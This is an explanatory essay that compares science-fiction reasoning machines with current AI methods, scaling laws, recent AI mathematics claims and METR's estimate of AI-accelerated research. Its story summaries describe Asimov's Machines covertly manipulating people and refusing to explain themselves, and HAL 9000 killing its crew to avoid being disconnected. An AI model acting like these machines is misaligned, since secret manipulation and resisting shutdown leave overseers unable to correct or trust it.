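# Can current AI methods produce the machine reasoning of science fiction?

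## What the stories imagined and how to test it

In science fiction, a reasoning machine is a computer or robot that reaches conclusions people could not reach themselves, often from very little evidence. In these stories, people act on its answers because it does not make mistakes. The writers who invented these machines rarely explained how they worked. Engineers build present-day artificial intelligence (AI) by a known method. They train a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on text and other data. They improve it by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, and they give it time and software tools to work with.

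Could that recipe, with more data, computing power and practice, produce the machines in the stories? Nobody could test that question as worded, because "the machines in the stories" covers several different abilities, and "that recipe" can mean the network alone or everything engineers attach to it. The stories are a good place to start, since they are more exact, and cast more doubt on their own machines, than their reputation suggests.

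### The machines

Isaac Asimov published "Franchise" in the magazine *If* in August 1955. In the story's 2008, the United States no longer holds a general vote. A government computer called Multivac picks one citizen, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, asks him questions, and works out from his answers how the country would have voted. According to a short review, the University of Sydney's *‘Franchise’ (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025), the interview lasts three hours and covers the price of eggs, how often Muller mows his lawn, his favourite colour and what he spends on gasoline. Asimov Reviews, a site about his fiction, treats the story as an extrapolation from the computers of the 1950s that predicted elections from a small number of votes. One of them, UNIVAC I, correctly predicted the 1952 presidential election. UNIVAC's forecast could be checked against the real count a few hours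 later, but Multivac's answer replaces the count, so nobody in the story can find out whether it was right.

Five years earlier, Asimov (1950) had given machines a harder job in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. Four Machines, one for each region, run the economy of a world of 3.3 billion people, and unemployment and shortages have disappeared. No human can check the Machines' work, because mathematicians designed one calculating brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated this through ten steps. Then small faults appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal two months behind schedule. When Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, has a Machine asked for an explanation, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the faults deliberately, to ease their political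 enemies out of positions of influence. When a manager tends to disobey, they adjust his instructions in advance so that his disobedience produces the result they want.

*The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything* (Adams, 1979), a passage from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, takes the same ambition to a comic extreme. Before its data banks are connected, the computer Deep Thought starts from "I think therefore I am" and deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax. Its builders then ask it for the answer to life, the universe and everything. It computes for seven and a half million years, returns forty-two, and suggests that they never knew what the question was.

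HAL 9000, which runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), stands for dependability. It describes computers of its series as "foolproof and incapable of error". The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a tongue-in-cheek guide by people who build such systems, calls this the most unreasonable research claim in the history of AI. HAL later reports a fault in the ship's antenna, apparently wrongly. When the crew plan to disconnect it, it kills most of them. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL malfunctions because it has been ordered to report accurately but also to hide the purpose of the mission, and it cannot do both.

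Asimov wrote the objection to all of these machines in his 1941 story "Reason". A robot named QT-1, or Cutie, works on a space station that beams energy to the planets. Cutie accepts nothing on authority. It starts from the one thing it feels sure of, that it exists because it thinks, and asks what caused it to exist. The two engineers on board say they built it. Cutie rejects this because it believes that no being can create another superior to itself, and the engineers are soft, need food and fall unconscious at intervals, while Cutie is strong and always awake. It concludes that its real maker must be more powerful than itself. Everyone on the station serves the energy converter, so Cutie decides that the converter is its maker and names it the Master.

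Evidence does not change Cutie's mind. When the engineers assemble another robot in front of it, Cutie answers that they merely put together parts the Master had made. It has read every book in the library and believes they are stories the Master supplied to weaker minds. One engineer gives up and says that logic can prove anything "if you pick the proper postulates". Then an electron storm hits the beam, and a deviation too small to see would burn hundreds of square miles of the Earth. Cutie holds the beam steady even though it does not believe in the Earth, so a machine can evidently do its job perfectly while being wrong about what the job is.

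### Deduction, induction, abduction

Cutie and Deep Thought both start from "I think, therefore I am." Cutie reasons its way to a false religion, while Deep Thought deduces that rice pudding exists, which is true but impossible to derive from that premise. Distinguishing three kinds of inference helps explain both results.

Deduction reaches a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. If the library shuts at six on Saturdays and today is Saturday, it shuts at six today. Induction goes from observed cases to further ones. If the bus has been late every Monday for two months, it will probably be late next Monday. Abduction goes from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. If the street is wet in the morning, it probably rained in the night. A burst pipe would also explain the wet street, so it would help to check whether the roofs of parked cars are wet too.

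Only deduction guarantees its conclusion, and it can do so only because the conclusion adds no fact that the premises lacked. The rice pudding joke relies on this limit, since a world could contain a thinker and no pudding, and even a very clever thinker couldn't deduce one from the other without looking. The core of Cutie's argument is respectable deduction, but it rests on a premise about creators and superiors that Cutie never tested. The argument's last step, which picks out the converter, is an abduction from a very short list of candidates.

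"The Evitable Conflict" contains a better example. Byerley considers broken circuits, false data and managers who ignore instructions as possible causes of the faults, and Calvin adds deliberate action by the Machines. More than one of these would produce the same surplus of steel, and she calls her own choice "a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots". Her conclusion rests mostly on that experience. A reasoner's *prior* is what it considers likely before it sees the evidence at hand, and the less evidence there is, the more the conclusion depends on the prior.

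### What the machine would have to do

Without their plots, the stories make separate demands, and a system could meet one and fail another.

Multivac, Deep Thought and the fast thinkers in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" all need *inference from limited information*. Yudkowsky's thinkers work out another world's physics from a slow series of images. This ability is easy to test by giving a system a few of the facts, asking it for the rest and comparing its answers with the hidden facts.

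The Machines must *choose among many interacting options*. Steel output affects the canal, the canal affects the demand for labour, and managers react to the Machines' instructions. Each Machine also assumes the other three are correct, so one false answer spoils the plans of all four. These choices are harder to test because nobody sees what a rejected plan would have done.

HAL claims *dependability*, which means making few errors and also having good *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance, about ninety should happen. The Machines' admirers expect so few errors that Byerley is alarmed when waste in the Eastern Region rises from about a thousandth of one percent of turnover to just under a tenth of one percent.

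Finally, the machines do all this *on any subject and at great volume*. A chess program that no person can beat chooses superbly, but only in chess. At great volume, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. A system that errs once in ten thousand decisions would be more accurate than most offices, but if it made a hundred million decisions a day, as a system running a world economy might, it would make ten thousand mistakes a day.

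### Two standards, tried on "Franchise"

The machine's reasoning can be measured against the truth (the *strong standard*) or against people (the *modest standard*). To meet the strong standard, the machine must do what the stories show and reach sound conclusions from almost no evidence, with practically no errors. To meet the modest standard, it must reason and choose better than the best human experts who have the same information. That is still hard, since no one person is the best expert on everything.

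A small calculation shows how little one voter's answer would change Multivac's forecast in "Franchise". Suppose that polls and past results leave the race level before the interview, so that Multivac's prior estimate of candidate A's national share is 50%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. One voter, drawn at random, then says that he will vote for A. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the estimate of A's share to 50.08% and A's chance of winning from 50% to about 51.6% (if the prior is a beta distribution, the usual choice for a proportion). Three hours of questions would yield more than that one answer, and Multivac does not choose Muller at random. Still, to predict a level race, Multivac would need his replies to provide information about tens of millions of strangers, and what he says about his lawn would mostly provide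 information about him.

So a machine could pass the modest test and fail the strong one with the same forecasts. Give the best human forecasters the same polls, the same census and the same transcript of the interview, and let both sides put probabilities on a hundred elections. If the machine's probabilities turn out closer to the results, it meets the modest standard for this task, even if it favoured the wrong candidate in a third of the close races. Multivac has to be right every time. (It takes many elections to tell, since in a two-way race a coin is right half the time. Researchers do run milder versions, in which a language model predicts a public from a few of its members.)

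The plot notes on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, give another reading of the story, in which Multivac already has almost all the data it needs and uses Muller to fill the gaps. This is a fan's interpretation, not Asimov's own account, but it changes the feat considerably, because Multivac would no longer be drawing conclusions about a whole nation from one man. Freedom from error would still be a remarkable claim, but "almost no evidence" would no longer describe what Multivac has. Multivac would also look rather like a current AI system, with an enormous store of knowledge built up beforehand and a short exchange at the end.

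### How a current system works

Engineers build such a system in stages, starting with *pretraining*. They take a very large body of text (often with images and sound), cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the network produces a probability for each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This reduces the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text, which would reach zero only if the network gave every actual token a probability of 1. The network learns whatever improves its predictions, including grammar and the names of capital cities, without anyone entering these by hand. What it learns serves as its prior for everything it does later.

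Pretraining already loosens one limit that Asimov placed on his Machines. An official explains that they cannot replace cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it crackle and touching it with the tongue. The buyers cannot say what they base the grade on, so the Machine has no data to work from. A neural network may well learn to grade cotton without that explanation, if someone finds a way to record the tufts and collects enough of these recordings with the buyers' grades.

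A freshly pretrained network can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Engineers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, and then use *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, the stage that matters most for reasoning. The model receives problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that has to pass a set of tests. It writes many attempts at each. The training program makes the steps that led to accepted answers more probable and the others less so. No human has to demonstrate a solution, because the checker only has to recognise one. The method is much harder to apply where no checker exists, as with Byerley's problems, since nobody can verify today the best steel output for next year.

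A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot do a long calculation within one token, but it can write down a partial result and use it in later steps. For 47 × 36 it might write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the total, 1,692. *Test-time compute* is the computation used to answer a question, such as Deep Thought's seven and a half million years of calculation, as opposed to the computation used to train the model. Engineers can increase it by allowing a longer chain of thought, or by having the model answer many times and keeping the most common answer or one that a checker accepts.

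The *harness* is the software around the model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. To get a fact or a calculation, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The harness runs the search or the program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Because the model can read only a limited amount at once, the harness can store notes. It can also start parallel copies of the model and return work that fails an automatic check. In ordinary use the network's own numbers stay fixed, so whatever the system finds out while working exists only in the text and the notes.

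### The model alone, or everything around it

"Current methods" in the *narrow sense* means a trained language model that works alone, by writing text. The *broad sense* adds tools, code execution, stored notes, many parallel copies and automatic checking.

To multiply two fifty-digit numbers by the method taught in school, a model working alone has to write out 2,500 single-digit products and add them without a mistake. A model with tools writes one line of code and gets the exact answer. Failure at the long method is evidence about reasoning in the narrow sense, which concerns the network alone, but almost no evidence about the broad sense, which concerns the whole system. Similarly, a correct answer from the whole system does not establish that the network can reason through the problem, because a calculator, a search engine or a checker may have done the hard part. The broad sense is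 the right one for deciding whether a machine could manage a steel industry, and the narrow sense is the right one for deciding whether neural networks reason.

The fictional machines fit the broad sense better. Data reach the Machines through a screening system with human and mechanical checks, and a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with its other data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. HAL has a twin on Earth that double-checks its decisions. But such checks catch some errors far better than others. The official who describes the Iowa test concedes that a consistent set of false data could get through. He thinks it nearly impossible for anyone to construct one, but Cutie did so in two days. Automatic checking has the same weakness today. It works best where someone can state in advance what a right answer looks like, which isn't possible for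 many of the questions that people in the stories bring to their machines.

People hold three main positions on this question. The first is that scaling up current pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute will bring these systems to the modest standard and probably well past it. The second is that current methods lack something essential, so systems built with them will keep failing at some part of reasoning, however large they grow, until researchers find a different method. The third is that no method could do what the stories show, because scraps of evidence often do not contain the answer and many choices involve more possibilities than any computer could work through.

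## The case that scaling current methods is enough

Supporters of scaling expect it to bring current methods to at least the modest standard. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more continues to bring predictable gains. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said much the same about training in a January 2025 essay on export controls, and added that reinforcement learning was still very early on its own scaling curve.

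Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more guarded in December 2025. He said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go and that it might be all they need for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason as people do. But he suspected they would also need one or two more breakthroughs. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested when the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model.

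The argument has four premises. Performance improves predictably with scale. Developers can scale reinforcement learning and test-time compute as well as pretraining. Models have gained abilities that critics called out of reach, without fundamentally new methods. And AI now speeds up AI research, so the remaining gaps will close faster than earlier ones did.

### What twelve times the data buys

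The best-known formula for the first premise is from 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which is the average −log p per token that pretraining reduces, so a lower L means better prediction. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and B set the size of the two parts that scaling can reduce, and the exponents a and b set how fast those parts shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

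To halve the data term B/D^b, a developer has to double D^b, which means multiplying D by 2^(1/b). With b = 0.28 that is 2^3.57, or about 12. Halving the term again takes another factor of 12, so about 140 times the original data. (The factor is sensitive to the fit. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and got an exponent near 0.37, which would bring 12 down to between six and seven.)

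DeepMind's model from that work, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163). Training on twelve times the data would lower that to about 1.86. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the token that actually comes next would rise from 14.4% to 15.6%, and no amount of scaling could raise it above 18.5%.

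That is a poor return on data alone, but the curve has no point at which improvement stops, and a company can fit it on small models to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. As Altman's logarithm implies, multiplying resources by a given factor yields a similar improvement each time. Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing budgets, which AI companies have so far managed to raise.

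Because loss measures prediction rather than reasoning, optimists point to test results as evidence of reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assigns each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, choosing the values that make 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − d))) fit the models' actual scores as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models whose ability is far above the difficulty all score close to 100%, so the benchmark no longer separates them, and the index depends on a supply of harder tests.

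Epoch reports that the best ECI score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is roughly when developers began to scale something other than pretraining.

### More practice, more thinking time

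When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed the same pattern for the compute used on each answer. Optimists read these as two further scaling laws. They matter because the supply of human text is limited, while a model can generate as many attempts at a problem as its developer will pay for. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

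Test-time compute can be powerful even in its simplest form, which is to let a model attempt the same problem many times. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, it has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. If an automatic checker can recognise the right answer, the model and checker together will solve the problem about 95% of the time. Without a checker, the user doesn't know which of the 300 answers are right, and on average only three are.

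### Mathematics, from 5% to open problems

The best evidence for the third premise comes from mathematics. Epoch's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems with definite answers that a program can check, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. According to a September report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set that month, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

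The two percentages come from different problem sets, but the corrections cannot explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty and no model got credit for any of them, a model that solved two or three of the other 29 would score only about 10%. OpenAI's access is a more serious worry, because the company paid for the original FrontierMath problems and could see many of them, as Epoch disclosed in January 2025.

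Open problems avoid that worry because no answer key exists. The proofs still have to be checked, and much of the checking is now done in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about.

OpenAI made the first of the year's largest claims on 8 September. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, and it came with a written proof and a Lean version. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The next day, TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that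 Clay had not accepted the proof and that two mathematicians were disputing credit with OpenAI. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute bears on the third premise, because how much reasoning the machine did depends on where the ideas came from.

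Outsiders have partly checked this proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution and the mismatch is probably not fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still counted only one of Clay's seven problems as solved, the Poincaré conjecture. Clay's rules require publication and then a two-year wait, so the lack of a prize by November is little evidence that the proof is wrong.

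On the day Hansen's study was published, OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Releasing hundreds of papers at once slows outside checking. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that were almost impossible for people to follow.

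OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It released its model's output for a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a thin needle within as little space as possible, and for a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem, so experts could start work on both. The third claim was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as sound mathematics, which is half of another Clay problem. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code matched the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. That makes it the best checked of these results, though according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee does not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI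 had not shared.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Reports differ on how far the proof has been checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified it. The newspaper's other article says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement is the real hypothesis. Both could be true, if the specialists only confirmed that the code runs. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a Navier–Stokes paper that day. No outsider had yet checked that paper, and it depended on a numerical certificate the two had not released.

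Fewer results have been checked than the headlines suggest, but those that have still count against the claim, made in 2024, that language models could never do original mathematics. It is less clear what they show about "no change of principle". OpenAI has not released the models behind its proofs, so outsiders can't easily tell what is new in them. People also supplied some of the direction. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, after which Claude, he wrote, "far outpaced me". The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished that part by the 1990s. He knows of no such foundation for the other half, the mass gap, and guesses that it is "pretty far off".

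### AI that speeds up AI research

The fourth premise matters most for how soon any remaining gaps might close. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated it inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using internal test scores, data on training and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

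METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and an analysis that included all developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

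Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these figures. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check.

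The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a smaller speed-up from the public scores, about 1.4, after allowing for the fact that one model, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic left visible (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders have to take METR's word for it. Anthropic's position has moved towards METR's. In August it put the speed-up below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's later filing for its stock-market listing said that it had crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

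Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect: in informal polls and interviews, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but a twelvefold gain in some work is compatible with a twofold gain overall. If AI does 55% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the time. Even infinitely fast AI on that 55% would make the whole only 2.2 times as fast, so larger gains would have to come from speeding up the rest. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal estimate that some colleagues disagree with, applies similar economic reasoning to the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic merges per day and estimates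 that a researcher's output has more than doubled.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes OpenAI's data as evidence against the optimists. He calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, far shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. Both readings can be right, because the agents are improving quickly from a level well below what the benchmark charts suggest.

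### Where the argument is weakest

Loss can fall without reasoning improving, because most tokens in ordinary text need no reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on an inference, and the probability a model gives to the correct token in those cases rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(9)/1000, about 0.002, which would be hard to see on any scaling curve. A model could lower its loss by much more than that by learning more names and idioms. Optimists can fairly reply that they no longer rely on loss, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers directly and the ECI measures test scores. But their argument then rests on newer trends rather than on a well-studied formula.

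The second weakness is that most important choices, unlike problems in mathematics, don't have checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked into this directly in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test takes judgement about what is worth measuring, and so does much of the Machines' work in "The Evitable Conflict".

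Amodei conceded part of this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said he had some doubt, mainly about tasks that nobody can readily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, but that skills learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over to others. METR's account of how it could be wrong gives him some support. METR warns, in uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that Anthropic's index favours checkable tasks and so may overstate progress, but adds that growth in the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects. Researchers can measure how far skills carry over, and so far the results on judgement are much weaker than those on proofs.

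Finally, the ECI line shows how fast scores have risen, but not why they should keep rising. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, progress would slow when budgets stop growing. Optimists answer that the fourth premise gives a reason for continued progress, because better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. METR's report persuaded several forecasters that this loop is running. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a much smaller speed-up this year, said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

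The loop speeds up if each generation of models speeds up research by more than it adds to the work needed for the next, and dies down if it adds more work than that. Suppose that a new generation takes six months to develop, and that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each further generation also takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the intervals shrink to 4.8 months, then 3.8, then 3.1. If it takes 1.8 times as much work, they lengthen to 7.2 months, then 8.6, then 10.4. According to passages quoted by thezvi, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that would help to tell the two cases apart.

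## The case that current methods lack something essential

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI experts. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some may have changed their minds since, because the survey came before most of the results in mathematics. The best-known critics think that current methods lack something reasoning needs, and that larger systems of the same kind would lack it too, however large the budget.

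Researchers who think current methods lack something essential disagree about what is missing. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think neural networks are bad at exact rules. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, think networks learn in the wrong way.

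### Exact rules

Chollet argues in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that a trained network is a complicated curve fitted through its training data, which gives sensible answers between the examples and close to them. This works well for tasks in which similar inputs have similar answers, such as recognising a dog in a new photograph, but poorly for arithmetic. The sums 4,989 + 1 and 4,999 + 1 differ in only one digit, but the second requires carrying all the way to the thousands. According to Chollet, a network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still gets some wrong, because it estimates the answer from similar sums instead of following the procedure children learn at school.

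An early version of ChatGPT made a related mistake when users asked which was heavier, ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers. It answered that they weighed the same, which is the right answer to the familiar trick question about one kilo of each. Chollet concludes that language models store millions of small text-processing programs and can look up a suitable one, but have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time" when a new problem needs a new program.

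Chollet's remedy is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns each example's input into its output. Two or three examples can be enough to find the right program, but there are far too many candidates to try them all. With 50 basic operations, there are 50^10, or about 98 million billion, programs of ten steps. Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search, much as experience guides a programmer. If the network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 3^10, or 59,049, programs would remain.

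In March 2026 he described a more radical plan on the podcast Lightcone. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the interview, his company Ndea wants to replace the network itself with compact symbolic models, and to find them by a new method he calls symbolic descent. It follows the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

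where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to correct whatever it gets wrong about the data D. Take a list of the even numbers from 2 to 2,000. Storing each of the thousand numbers in 11 bits takes 11,000 bits, while the instruction "count up in twos from 2 to 2,000" takes 256 bits as ordinary text. If the list contains five misprints, recording their positions and values adds about 105 bits, and the rule is still about thirty times shorter than the list. Someone who has the rule can also continue the series, which the stored list gives no help with.

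Chollet puts the plan's chance of success at only about 10 to 15%, though he expects AGI from some method around 2030. A small independent experiment suggests that symbolic search is at least cheap. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It did better when combined with a neural system. But Chollet says that systems based on large language models have already saturated ARC-AGI-2, so his remedy still has to be shown to compete on ability.

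Marcus has long criticised how neural networks handle rules. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the network learned to put 0 at the end and got odd numbers wrong. A person would probably infer the rule "write down whatever digit you see", which has a variable that can stand for either digit. Marcus wants AI systems to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, variables and rules of this kind.

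Marcus's view changed little in 2026. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* (February), he repeated his 2012 warning that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences, and urged companies to work on alternatives to language models. In September he estimated that GPT-6 Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had written, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). They wrote the criteria in 2024 for a bet on whether AI would meet at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The list is a fairer test than most in this debate because neither side can change it after seeing the results.

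Marcus found it harder to classify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. He also called the proof inelegant, citing a length of 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this figure was Alpöge's joke and the real one is 60,000. Landymore also quotes a joint statement in which the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library, and the organisation behind Lean itself declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Marcus's point about guidance still holds, but it concerns how much Claude can do unaided,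 not whether the steps Claude did supply were reasoning.

### Learning from little experience

LeCun argues that predicting text gives a system little practice at predicting the physical world, because writers leave out what every reader already knows, such as that a cup on a table moves when someone drags the table. Developers now add images and video to the training data, but LeCun thinks that predicting every detail of a video is a mistake too, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move.

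In a 2022 position paper he proposed that networks should predict in an abstract representation instead. One network, the encoder, turns the present scene into a list of numbers, s, and the next scene into another list, s′. A second network, the predictor, predicts s′ from s, and training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the real s′. The encoder can therefore drop the leaves and keep the position of an approaching car. It could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, which would be useless, so designers must add a safeguard to keep the numbers varied.

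The approach has produced useful but modest results, which are still far from general reasoning. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

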